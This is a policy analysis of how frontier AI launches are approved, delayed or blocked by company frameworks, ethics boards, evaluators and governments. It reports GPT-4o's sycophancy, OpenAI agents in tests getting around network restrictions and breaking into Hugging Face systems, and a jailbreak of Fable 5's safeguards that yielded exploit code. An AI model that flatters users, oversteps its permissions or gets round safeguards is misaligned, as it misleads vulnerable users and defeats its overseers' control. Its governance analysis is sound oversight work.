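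Google DeepMind gives committees the main role in its Frontier Safety Framework. When a model reaches a dangerous ability listed in the framework, staff must prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the model is acceptably safe. The February 2025 version allows general release only after "the appropriate corporate governance body" finds that argument adequate. It gives several examples of such bodies, including an AGI Safety Council and a Responsibility and Safety Council, but does not specify which one would make the final decision on a given model or who its members are. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended these reviews to some large internal deployments.

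| Company | Who recommends | Who approves | Who can refuse or reverse | Who else learns of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | In-house specialists | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Trust, if marginal risk is a major reason for going ahead | At least 200 staff see the full report; the public sees an edited one |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive, or someone he designates | Board | The board's Safety and Security Committee |
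| Google DeepMind (2025) | Staff who prepare the safety case | A corporate governance body | Nobody named | Governments, for some serious risks that remain without safeguards |

### Clauses about rivals

All three companies have left themselves room to do less if their competitors do less. Anthropic's change was the most conspicuous, because it had promised the opposite. GovAI explain that Anthropic's 2023 policy committed it to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic restated the commitment in 2024 and removed it on 24 February 2026. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, under the new policy Anthropic would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released one as good or better.

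Anthropic's reason is that the danger to the world depends on what every developer does. If a careful company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic concedes that this has not yet happened but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic replaced the pledge with conditional promises. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a "highly capable" model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safeguards, it will delay until its own are at least as good. A model counts as "highly capable" only if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost,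 or if AI is dramatically speeding up AI progress. These promises don't require a delay for a less capable model, or in the situation people worry about most, when several companies are about equally advanced and one of them is careless. In other cases, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

People who follow Anthropic disagree about whether it broke its promise. Holden Karnofsky personally defends the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), pointing out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might if other developers made no similar commitments. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of his post replies that if the policy applied only if others joined in, Anthropic could have written it that way from the start. Zvi Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with announcing the change openly in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026),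 but argues that people had relied on the promise and that breaking it makes future agreements harder. In his second post on the policy, he calls the new version a plan of action and advises readers to treat it as one.

Karnofsky is right that Anthropic reserved the right to amend its promise. But that right did not make the promise conditional in the meantime, and most people who read "we will pause" would have taken it literally. Any other company can change its framework in the same way, just when following it begins to require sacrifices.

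The clause in OpenAI's April 2025 framework is narrower. If another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided it judges that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly admits the change, and keeps its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The public admission is useful because it gives critics something to contest. Requiring stronger safeguards than the other developer's is less useful, because a company can meet that condition with very weak safeguards if its competitor is reckless. Google DeepMind's clause is the vaguest. In the February 2025 version, the company's adoption of its own protocols "may depend on" whether other organisations adopt similar ones.

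When each developer considers only the marginal risk of its own launch, most of the total risk can go unaccounted for. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five companies can each launch a similar model. The chance of a catastrophe is 6 per cent if one launches, 9.5 per cent if four do and 10 per cent if all five do. Each company assumes the other four will launch, concludes that its own launch adds only half a percentage point, and goes ahead. Together they have accounted for 2.5 points of the 10-point risk, and nobody has taken responsibility for the other 7.5.

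Still, a company that truly cannot influence the others would give up a lot by stopping and remove only half a point of risk. A clause about rivals is therefore defensible if the company has to prove that the rivals exist and won't stop. Saunders warns developers against hurrying because they assume, without checking, that a competitor is close. He would have them write down in advance what would make them leave the race. Anthropic's policy comes closest to this by requiring any Risk Report that relies on marginal risk to include a comparison with competitors and a record of the company's efforts to get governments to act.

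### GPT-4o, April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to launch an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model. Within days, users were complaining that it flattered them. OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts, which could be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis. On 2 May 2025, the company published an unusually frank account of the launch decision, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. Researchers use "sycophancy" to mean a model's tendency to please the user at the expense of the truth.

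When OpenAI was deciding whether to launch the update, the standard automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in a comparison with the old version seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. A launch test for sycophancy might have settled the matter, but OpenAI had none, although staff had been discussing the problem for a while.

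OpenAI gave the favourable numbers more weight than the testers' unease and launched the model. In its account, the company attributes the decision to "we", without naming anyone, and says it later recognised that this was the wrong call. By Sunday 27 April it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It could do this because it had kept control of the weights.

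The favourable numbers were weaker evidence than they looked. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people often approve of being flattered, so a sycophantic model would probably do well in a trial of what users like. Suppose, using made-up figures, that one update in ten is badly sycophantic, and that sycophantic updates win the user trial 90 per cent of the time and sound ones 80 per cent. A win then raises the chance that the update is sycophantic only from 10 to 11 per cent. If expert testers feel uneasy about 60 per cent of sycophantic updates and 10 per cent of sound ones, their unease raises that chance to about 43 per cent. A vague worry from people who know what to look for can therefore deserve more weight than a precise measurement of what users like.

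OpenAI said it would in future treat behaviour problems, such as deception and unreliability, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when it could not measure them well and the user trials looked good. The Preparedness Framework would probably not have helped, because flattery is not one of the dangers it covers. An approval process designed to prevent catastrophes can miss a harm that is minor for each person but affects hundreds of millions of people.

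### GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026

OpenAI made the opposite choice about GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October 2026. On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company was shelving the release. In internal tests, the model had sometimes done things it was not authorised to do.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts how, between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's training runs and security tests got around network restrictions and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its significance until an audit in July. A model that oversteps its permissions is much more worrying when it can act on real computers than when it can only write text.

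OpenAI made the decision itself, based on its own tests. Under the April 2025 framework, the chief executive or someone he designates makes such decisions. The deciding criterion was whether the company could rely on the model to stay within its limits, and the company gave this more weight than a release date only weeks away.

The 2026 decision does not show that OpenAI had fully learned the lesson of GPT-4o. In 2025 the warning was a feeling that testers could not quantify, and the measurements favored launch. In 2026 the warning came from the tests themselves. OpenAI might decide differently in the harder case, where a model passes its tests but experienced people still don't trust it. Shelving a public release also does not necessarily stop staff from using the model, and misuse by the public was not the main danger here.

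### Anthropic's delay, November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the first stage of training its next one from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that the company would also wait 14 days before using newly trained models for research on their successors. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reported that Anthropic had postponed some launches because its safeguards against misuse were too weak. Amodei said the training delay was a precaution, not a response to any particular incident, and promised to extend it if the company was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January.

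No rival had agreed to do the same, so the delay is evidence that a company under competitive pressure can sometimes slow down alone. Six weeks is also a meaningful delay in an industry where, by Amodei's estimate, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the delay came at an easy time for Anthropic. Its *Announcements* show that it had launched two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The shares rose by 15.9 per cent on the day Anthropic announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was also facing growing criticism from AI safety researchers and campaigners who had once been its closest allies. One day's share price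 is weak evidence of what investors want, but even if they welcomed this delay, it doesn't show whether a company would make one that investors strongly opposed.

### A named owner, a date, a number and a stop

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a simple way to tell a working procedure from a statement of good intentions. They want every developer to explain in public who can say no to a decision, and they accept an explanation only if it includes four things: the name of the person who owns the decision, because a committee or a job title is too easy to hide behind; the date the arrangement began or will begin; a number that others can check, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge; and a description of a stop that someone has used or tested, or an admission that there has been none. They would rather read "we have not yet stopped anything" than a description of a process.

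Three of the four authors disclose that they develop tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in persuading companies to keep better records. That is a reason to be careful with their larger claims, such as the prediction that companies with good records will sell more. It does not affect the test, which anyone can apply for free.

| Company | Named owner | Date | Number | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
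| Anthropic | Partly: two job titles, one of them held by a well-known person | Yes: 8 July 2026 | Partly: deadlines and numbers of readers, but no count of decisions challenged or changed | Used: releases and training delayed in November 2026 |
| OpenAI | Partly: the chief executive, or someone he designates | Yes: April 2025 for the version described here | No count of decisions challenged or changed | Used: GPT-4o after launch, GPT-6.1 Astra before it |
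| Google DeepMind | No: one of several committees | Yes: February and September 2025 | No count of decisions challenged or changed | None described in the framework |

The stops deserve less credit than the table suggests. Anthropic's chief executive announced a delay to his own company's work, and OpenAI shelved its own model. These cases show that leaders can stop a launch when they want to, but not that the Responsible Scaling Officer or the Safety Advisory Group could stop one that the chief executive wanted, which is the situation these offices exist for. A company could test this with a rehearsal in which the officer orders a halt to a minor launch on an unannounced date and outside observers record whether the launch stops.

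Companies could easily supply the missing numbers. Suppose a company reported that it had made 40 launch decisions in a year, that staff had formally challenged 12, and that it had changed five and cancelled one. A reader would learn more from those figures than from pages describing the company's procedures. Managers could inflate the figures by encouraging trivial challenges, so an outsider would have to check a sample.

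Naming the owner can also make that person too cautious. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention the surgeon who keeps his death rate low by refusing the sickest patients. An executive who fears personal blame might likewise hold back a useful medical model, because nobody gets blamed for the patients it would have saved. They propose judging the owner on whether she disclosed the evidence and answered the warnings in writing, regardless of how the launch turned out. By that standard, the person who approved the GPT-4o update would have had to write down why they thought the testers were wrong.

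### Ethics boards

A company can also invite outsiders to examine its decisions. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Jonas Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier, 2023) sets out the choices a company faces when it creates such a board: what the board is responsible for, its legal form, who sits on it, how it decides and whether its decisions bind the company, and what resources it gets. A board inside the company can get information more easily, while a separate legal body can more easily resist pressure. For a launch, the most important choice is whether the board's decisions are binding, because a board that only advises can delay the launch or embarrass the company but cannot stop it from going ahead.

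On 26 March 2019, Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight people, who were to meet four times that year. Thousands of employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Another member withdrew. On 4 April, after the employee protest, Google abolished the council before it had met or given any advice.

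A board that did meet had a little more effect. In 2022, the ethics board of Axon, the American company that makes Taser stun guns, voted eight to four against a trial of drones armed with them. Shortly afterwards, following a school shooting in Texas, Axon announced that it would develop such drones for use in schools. Nine members of the board resigned in protest, which led the company to pause the project. But members can resign only once, and their resignation leaves the company without the people who objected.

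### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access to the company. Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same step. Both companies had previously relied mainly on outsiders who tested a particular model for a limited time. Evaluators with permanent access might also learn of a dangerous internal deployment when it begins, or hear from the engineers who first notice strange traffic on the network.

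In an earlier inspection, Anthropic invited METR, a California nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, to study its internal data and interview its staff. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, and its researchers attributed much of the acceleration to help from AI itself. This information is valuable to the public and to other deciders, but METR had no power to act on it.

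Anthropic's existing rules for outside review have a similar limit. The policy requires a review only if the Trust asks for one, or if a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits too much for readers to judge the report themselves. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they may publish their conclusions, except for confidential details. But they receive the report up to a week after the board and the Trust do and have 30 days to comment, so their criticism could arrive 37 days after the directors received the report, by which time the model may already have launched. Anthropic says it will try to move the review earlier.

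Amodei compared his embedded evaluators to the supervisors that governments place inside banks. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that bank supervisors have three advantages his plan omits. The bank does not choose whether to pay them. They follow a known series of steps, from a question to a warning to an order. If those steps fail, they can act, for instance by freezing a product. An evaluator with a desk and a pass can see, warn and perhaps publish, but the chief executive still makes the decision.

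| Outside check | What it can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory ethics board | Advise, object publicly, resign | Stop a launch, or prevent the company from abolishing the board |
| Ethics board with binding powers | Refuse a launch within its remit | Deal with decisions the company leaves outside that remit |
| Reviewers of Anthropic's Risk Reports | Read the full report and publish criticism | Make the company wait for them |
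| Embedded evaluators, as pledged in 2026 | Watch the work from inside and raise concerns early | Stop training, internal use or release |

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose using contracts to turn the evaluators into supervisors. All participating companies would pay into a common fund, so that none paid its own supervisors. The supervisors could stop actions on a short, published list, such as releasing a model above a stated level of ability or letting autonomous agents operate outside a sealed test environment. These powers would begin only when enough companies had joined, so that the first to sign would not be penalised. New York's banks did something similar before the United States had a central bank, through a clearing house that examined its members and could expel those that failed.

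The evaluators would still depend on the company for information, and many of the people qualified to do the job have worked for an AI developer or hope to. They also might not use their power to stop a launch. The Swiss financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest measure before the bank collapsed in 2023. Wrongly stopping a launch would have downsides too, so the company would need a quick way to appeal.

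Even so, the contract would be a clear improvement on the pledges, because it would give someone outside the company the power to say no. Its main weakness is that a company can leave. The voluntary accord that several developers signed at the White House in September 2026 has the same problem. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect a contract to be weakest when it is most needed, since a developer facing a stop on years of work could withdraw, restructure itself or move the work to another country. They conclude that it would take a law to bind a company that wants to leave.

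## When a government decides

Governments control launches in four main ways. They can require approval before release, restrict or withdraw a system afterwards, stop it with an emergency order, or review it with the developer's consent. These methods differ in who acts, when they act, what criterion they use, and how a developer can challenge a mistake.

### China: approval before launch

China comes closest to requiring permission in advance. Since August 2023, its Interim Measures on generative AI have applied to public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people, which covers most chatbots. Before launching such a service, a company must complete a security assessment and file the results with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. This is formally a filing, but it works much like a licence because officials can ask for changes or delay the application.

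A technical standard first issued in 2024 sets the pass rates. Testers put at least 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90 per cent of its answers must be acceptable. They also ask at least 300 questions that it should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95 per cent of them. Of at least 300 more that it should answer, it may refuse no more than 5 per cent. The 5 per cent limit is sensible, because otherwise a developer could pass with a model that refused nearly everything.

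Fixed pass rates make the decision more predictable, but they suit some dangers much better than others. The standard lists 31 risks, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state. It also covers discrimination and breaches of privacy. A 90 per cent pass rate may be tolerable for rude or biased answers but makes no sense for catastrophic ones, because a model that gave a workable recipe for a biological weapon once in 1,000 answers would still pass, with a score of 99.9 per cent.

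The Chinese rules also do not cover internal deployment, because a company has to file only if it offers a model to the public. A company that officials turn down can use the country's general procedures for challenging an administrative decision. These procedures offer little protection in a political case, since the Communist Party directs both the courts and the regulator.

### The European Union: power to withdraw a model

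The European Union lets developers launch general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, without its permission. Its AI Act has imposed duties on these developers since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce those duties on 2 August 2026. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a category that the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Their developers must notify the Commission, test for serious risks and reduce them, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents.

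If the Commission suspects a problem, it can demand documents and test the model itself. If its evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, it can order the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €600 million. The developer can challenge these decisions in the EU's courts.

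Acting after launch lets officials use evidence from millions of real users, which no earlier test can supply. This works well for a fault like the flattery in GPT-4o, which OpenAI could reverse in about a day, but badly if the first serious misuse is a disaster or the developer has published the weights. The Commission's power also stops at the EU's borders, so criminals elsewhere could still use the model.

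Whether a government acts before or after a launch can therefore depend on the kind of harm. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) recommend prompt containment for harms that are frequent and spread quickly. For harms that may be widespread and hard to reverse, they recommend tests and capability thresholds before deployment, with the option of shutting the system down later. But fewer than 30 per cent of the 24 countries they assessed had relatively stable arrangements for controlling deployment.

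### The United States: review by consent

American policy in 2026 began from the opposite position. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, opens by crediting American success in AI partly to his refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The order nevertheless set up a way for the government to examine powerful models early. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, officials get up to 30 days with a model before its developer gives it to other trusted partners. Those partners use their early access to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. A May draft had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had pushed for 14.

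The reviewers cannot refuse a launch, so if they and the developer disagree about the danger, the developer decides. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* explains that the order expressly disclaims any authority to create a licence, preclearance or permit for AI models. A developer that learns of a serious flaw from the review may fix it, and its partners gain time to repair their own systems.

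The administration did not publish the rules of its review, Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. Officials had met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other large companies at the White House in early August to settle how the government would deal with the most advanced models. In September, a coalition asked for the release of the resulting framework. Its letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), argues that Congress needs the framework to write its own rules, and that a democracy needs public oversight of a government that reviews AI models.

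The coalition is right about the criteria and the procedure. Officials have good reason to hide details of successful attacks and specific test questions, since a developer could train its model to answer those questions. But if the standard itself is secret, small companies cannot prepare for it and citizens cannot judge whether officials applied it fairly to large companies.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), each company is to monitor its models for dangerous behaviour during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor to check it again, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The Accord states only that it may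 make sense "over time" to turn these steps into law. Trump called it "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) points out that it has no formal enforcement mechanism.

According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed at a meeting on 3 December to form the Accord's internal teams and hire its auditors by 31 December. They also committed to minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027 and will "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same date. Anyone can check in February whether each company has an auditor. But the auditors assess whether the monitoring works, not whether a launch is acceptable, and they cannot stop a launch if they find that the monitoring doesn't work.

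### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed any licensing requirement, his Commerce Department demanded a licence for two AI models. Anthropic had launched the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use and had classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests resembling preparation for a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and repairing flaws in important software.

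Within days, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, reported a jailbreak of Fable 5, meaning a way of wording requests that got round its safeguards. Martijn Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, recounts that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the findings to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. About 24 hours of hurried exchanges followed. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. From then on, the company needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States.

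The letter did not cover American citizens or permanent residents. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, said the company would comply but disagreed with the decision. It complained that Lutnick had given no specific details of the danger and that officials had described the evidence only verbally.

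HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, a reposted trade-press article, reports that the restrictions were to stay in force until the department sent another letter, and that Anthropic could meanwhile apply for licences through the ordinary export website. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

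### The reported evidence

The government and Anthropic described the same jailbreak very differently. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts the government's case as presented by David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI. Sacks said that a highly credible partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak that made a cyber weapon operable. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls as a last resort when it refused. Neither of Anthropic's two statements mentions such a request.

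Anthropic says the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The model found several weaknesses and, for one of them, wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit it. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable models found the same weaknesses, and all eight that Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its own smaller models. If this account is right, the reported behaviour added almost no risk, because an attacker could have got the same help elsewhere.

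Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and Amazon's report was not public. The comparison shows that other models could do what the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to do, but a more determined attacker might still have got something worse from the same technique. Anthropic replies that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, despite thousands of hours of testing before the launch. It also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation later tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

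Officials may still have had reason to act before they knew all this. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* defends the order as the conservative choice of stopping the possible harm first and judging the technical merits later. That is a good argument for a pause of a few days, but it weakens with each further day that nobody publishes the evidence or offers the company a hearing, and the controls lasted 18 days.

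The order was also poorly matched to the danger. A jailbreak is as useful to a criminal in the United States as to one abroad, but the letter restricted only foreigners. It also covered Mythos 5, although the reported flaw was in Fable 5's safeguards and Mythos 5's users were organisations that Anthropic had chosen to defend important software. An order to block the specific technique within 48 hours would have addressed the problem more directly.

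Politics made the decision harder to trust. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier that year, after the company sought limits on how the military used its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls, and Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities. Rasser thinks the process was flawed even if no one can prove retaliation. Even if the technical case was sound, the government had no trusted procedure for checking one company's claim about another's product.

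### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department relied on export law, which mainly governs what American companies send abroad. It used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The department had already sent such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but the breadth of this order was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

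Lawyers disagreed about whether the law allowed this. Before the letter became public, Rozenshtein considered the legal basis plausible. Export rules cover "technology" as well as goods. Under these rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". A model's weights fit this rule well. But ordinary users never receive the weights, so controlling them would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign staff, including some of the researchers who might have fixed the flaw.

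To reach everyone else, the government would have to treat a conversation with the model as a release of technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls this "a considerable stretch". A user sends a question and gets an answer, without seeing the model's weights, design or source code. The department said in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release of technology, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if existing law clearly covered it.

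The government's best answer is distillation, in which someone trains a new model on a huge number of answers from an existing one. Anthropic had itself complained that Chinese companies were copying its models' abilities this way. A foreign user might therefore extract some of the technology without access to the weights. The *Harvard Law Review* essay replies that the deemed-export rule does not cover the version of an ordinary program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. It is hard to see why the possibility of slow and difficult reconstruction should bring a model under the rule when it does not do so for other software.

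The letter also cited a rule that concerns military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but Lutnick applied the restriction to all foreigners, whatever their nationality or occupation. The letter did not identify any military-intelligence use that the models made possible. On balance, the order was probably sound for the weights but weak for ordinary use, which was the part that mattered to the public.

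### The lawsuit and the restoration

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that had built its platform on Fable 5, brought the first legal challenge. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the company claimed "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026), Legion argued that the government had exceeded its powers under export and emergency law. It also argued that the model's answers were "informational materials", which Congress has shielded from some economic sanctions.

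The government began to ease its order three days later, on 26 June, when it allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* quotes the new letter, which listed the approved organisations in an annex and let their foreign employees use the model. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic made Fable 5 available again the next day. Because the order had ended, the court had little left to vacate, and whether access is an export remained unsettled.

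Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also blocked more of programmers' harmless requests, which made Fable 5 less useful. The company promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and computing power for official tests. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes the result as a "fragile truce".

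Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a post in which Lutnick announced that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". This approval was in effect a licence, issued within a month of the administration disclaiming licences and without a published standard that another developer could follow.

| Design | Who acts | When | Criterion | How a developer can object |
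|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's assessment and filing | Internet regulator | Before public launch | Pass rates on 31 listed risks, mostly about content | General administrative procedures, with courts under Party direction |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Usually after launch | Serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk | EU courts |
| Commerce Department's letter, June 2026 | Commerce Secretary | Three days after launch, with immediate effect | National security, without published details | Licence application, negotiation or a lawsuit |
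| US order of June 2026 and the Accord | Developer, with official reviewers or its own auditors | Before and after launch | An unpublished framework and the company's own controls | No need, since nobody can refuse the launch |

Governments should still have an emergency power, because a regulator that must spend months gathering evidence can't act in time when a model is already helping someone attack a power grid. But the power should have a short time limit, after which the government must either show its evidence to an independent judge or allow the model to be used again. Officials also need a common way to describe how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic and several partners have proposed scoring each one on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. A high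 score on all four would justify a much faster response than the evidence Anthropic described in June would.

### What the proposed American laws would count as too dangerous

Members of Congress and one AI company have proposed replacing such improvised orders with a legal power to block a model, but they propose very different criteria.

| Proposal | Who would decide | What would justify stopping a model | Position in December 2026 |
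|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | Introduced in the House; a Democratic co-author is reworking it |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, from a listed source | Private draft shared with Congress |
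| Senate negotiators' draft | The government, with a challenge in federal court | The government judges the model unsafe; details unsettled | No text published when reported in September |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress, through the ban itself | The system meets a definition of superintelligence | Introduced in both houses |

Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains that under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, its deployment or its developer's internal use of it. This is the broadest of the emergency powers, and it would cover internal use, which is otherwise unsupervised. How early the Secretary could act would depend on how courts interpret the word "imminent". A model that helps someone spend eight months preparing a biological attack creates a grave danger, but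 a court might not call it imminent until the eighth month, when it would be too late to withdraw the help.

Anthropic's draft is more precise. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. If registered outside evaluators found an imminent risk of this kind, they would have to warn the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Only that department could then ask a judge to halt the model, and no other federal agency could suspend it.

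An exact threshold produces odd results in cases close to it. Suppose officials expect a new model to help criminals attack 2,000 hospitals, at an average cost of $400,000 each, and to cause 40 deaths or serious injuries. The damage would total $800 million, so a judge could not halt the model, but could if the attacks hit 2,600 hospitals and the damage reached $1.04 billion. The court would also have to decide whether losses from thousands of separate attacks count together. The rule would not cover a model that caused even greater harm through bad medical advice, because medical advice is not on the list.

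These are reasonable drawbacks for a power that should be rare, provided other laws deal with the harms it omits. The rule also gives both sides a test to argue about in court. If Anthropic's description of the Amazon report is accurate, the government would have had great difficulty meeting that test in June. That favours the draft, although Anthropic wrote the rule and it would have protected the company. Baker Botts observes that no recently disclosed incident has caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. This is weak evidence that the threshold is too high, since its purpose is to prevent the first such disaster.

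The Senate draft would add a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The negotiators, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, had not settled how much power the government should hold or who should run the safety tests, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relays a Reuters report. The right to challenge the government's decision in court would let a developer correct a mistake, but a small company might run out of money before it won unless the court could suspend the decision while it considered the case.

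The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would prohibit releasing a superintelligent system, however safe its developer claimed it was, and pause advanced AI development until Congress had created an agency to protect the public. According to Crowell & Moring's summary, the bill's definition of superintelligence includes the ability to speed up AI research, to enter secured systems without permission, and to keep operating when a human tries to shut the system down. If any one of these were enough, the ban would probably cover systems that already exist, since OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers in July. If a system had to have all of them, a developer could avoid the ban by showing that its model reliably shuts down.

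The proposals also differ in who bears the burden of proof. Under the FRONTIER Act's emergency power and Anthropic's draft, a launch goes ahead unless the government can show that the danger is great enough to justify stopping it. A ban or a licence requirement reverses that burden, so a system stays off the market while its danger is uncertain.

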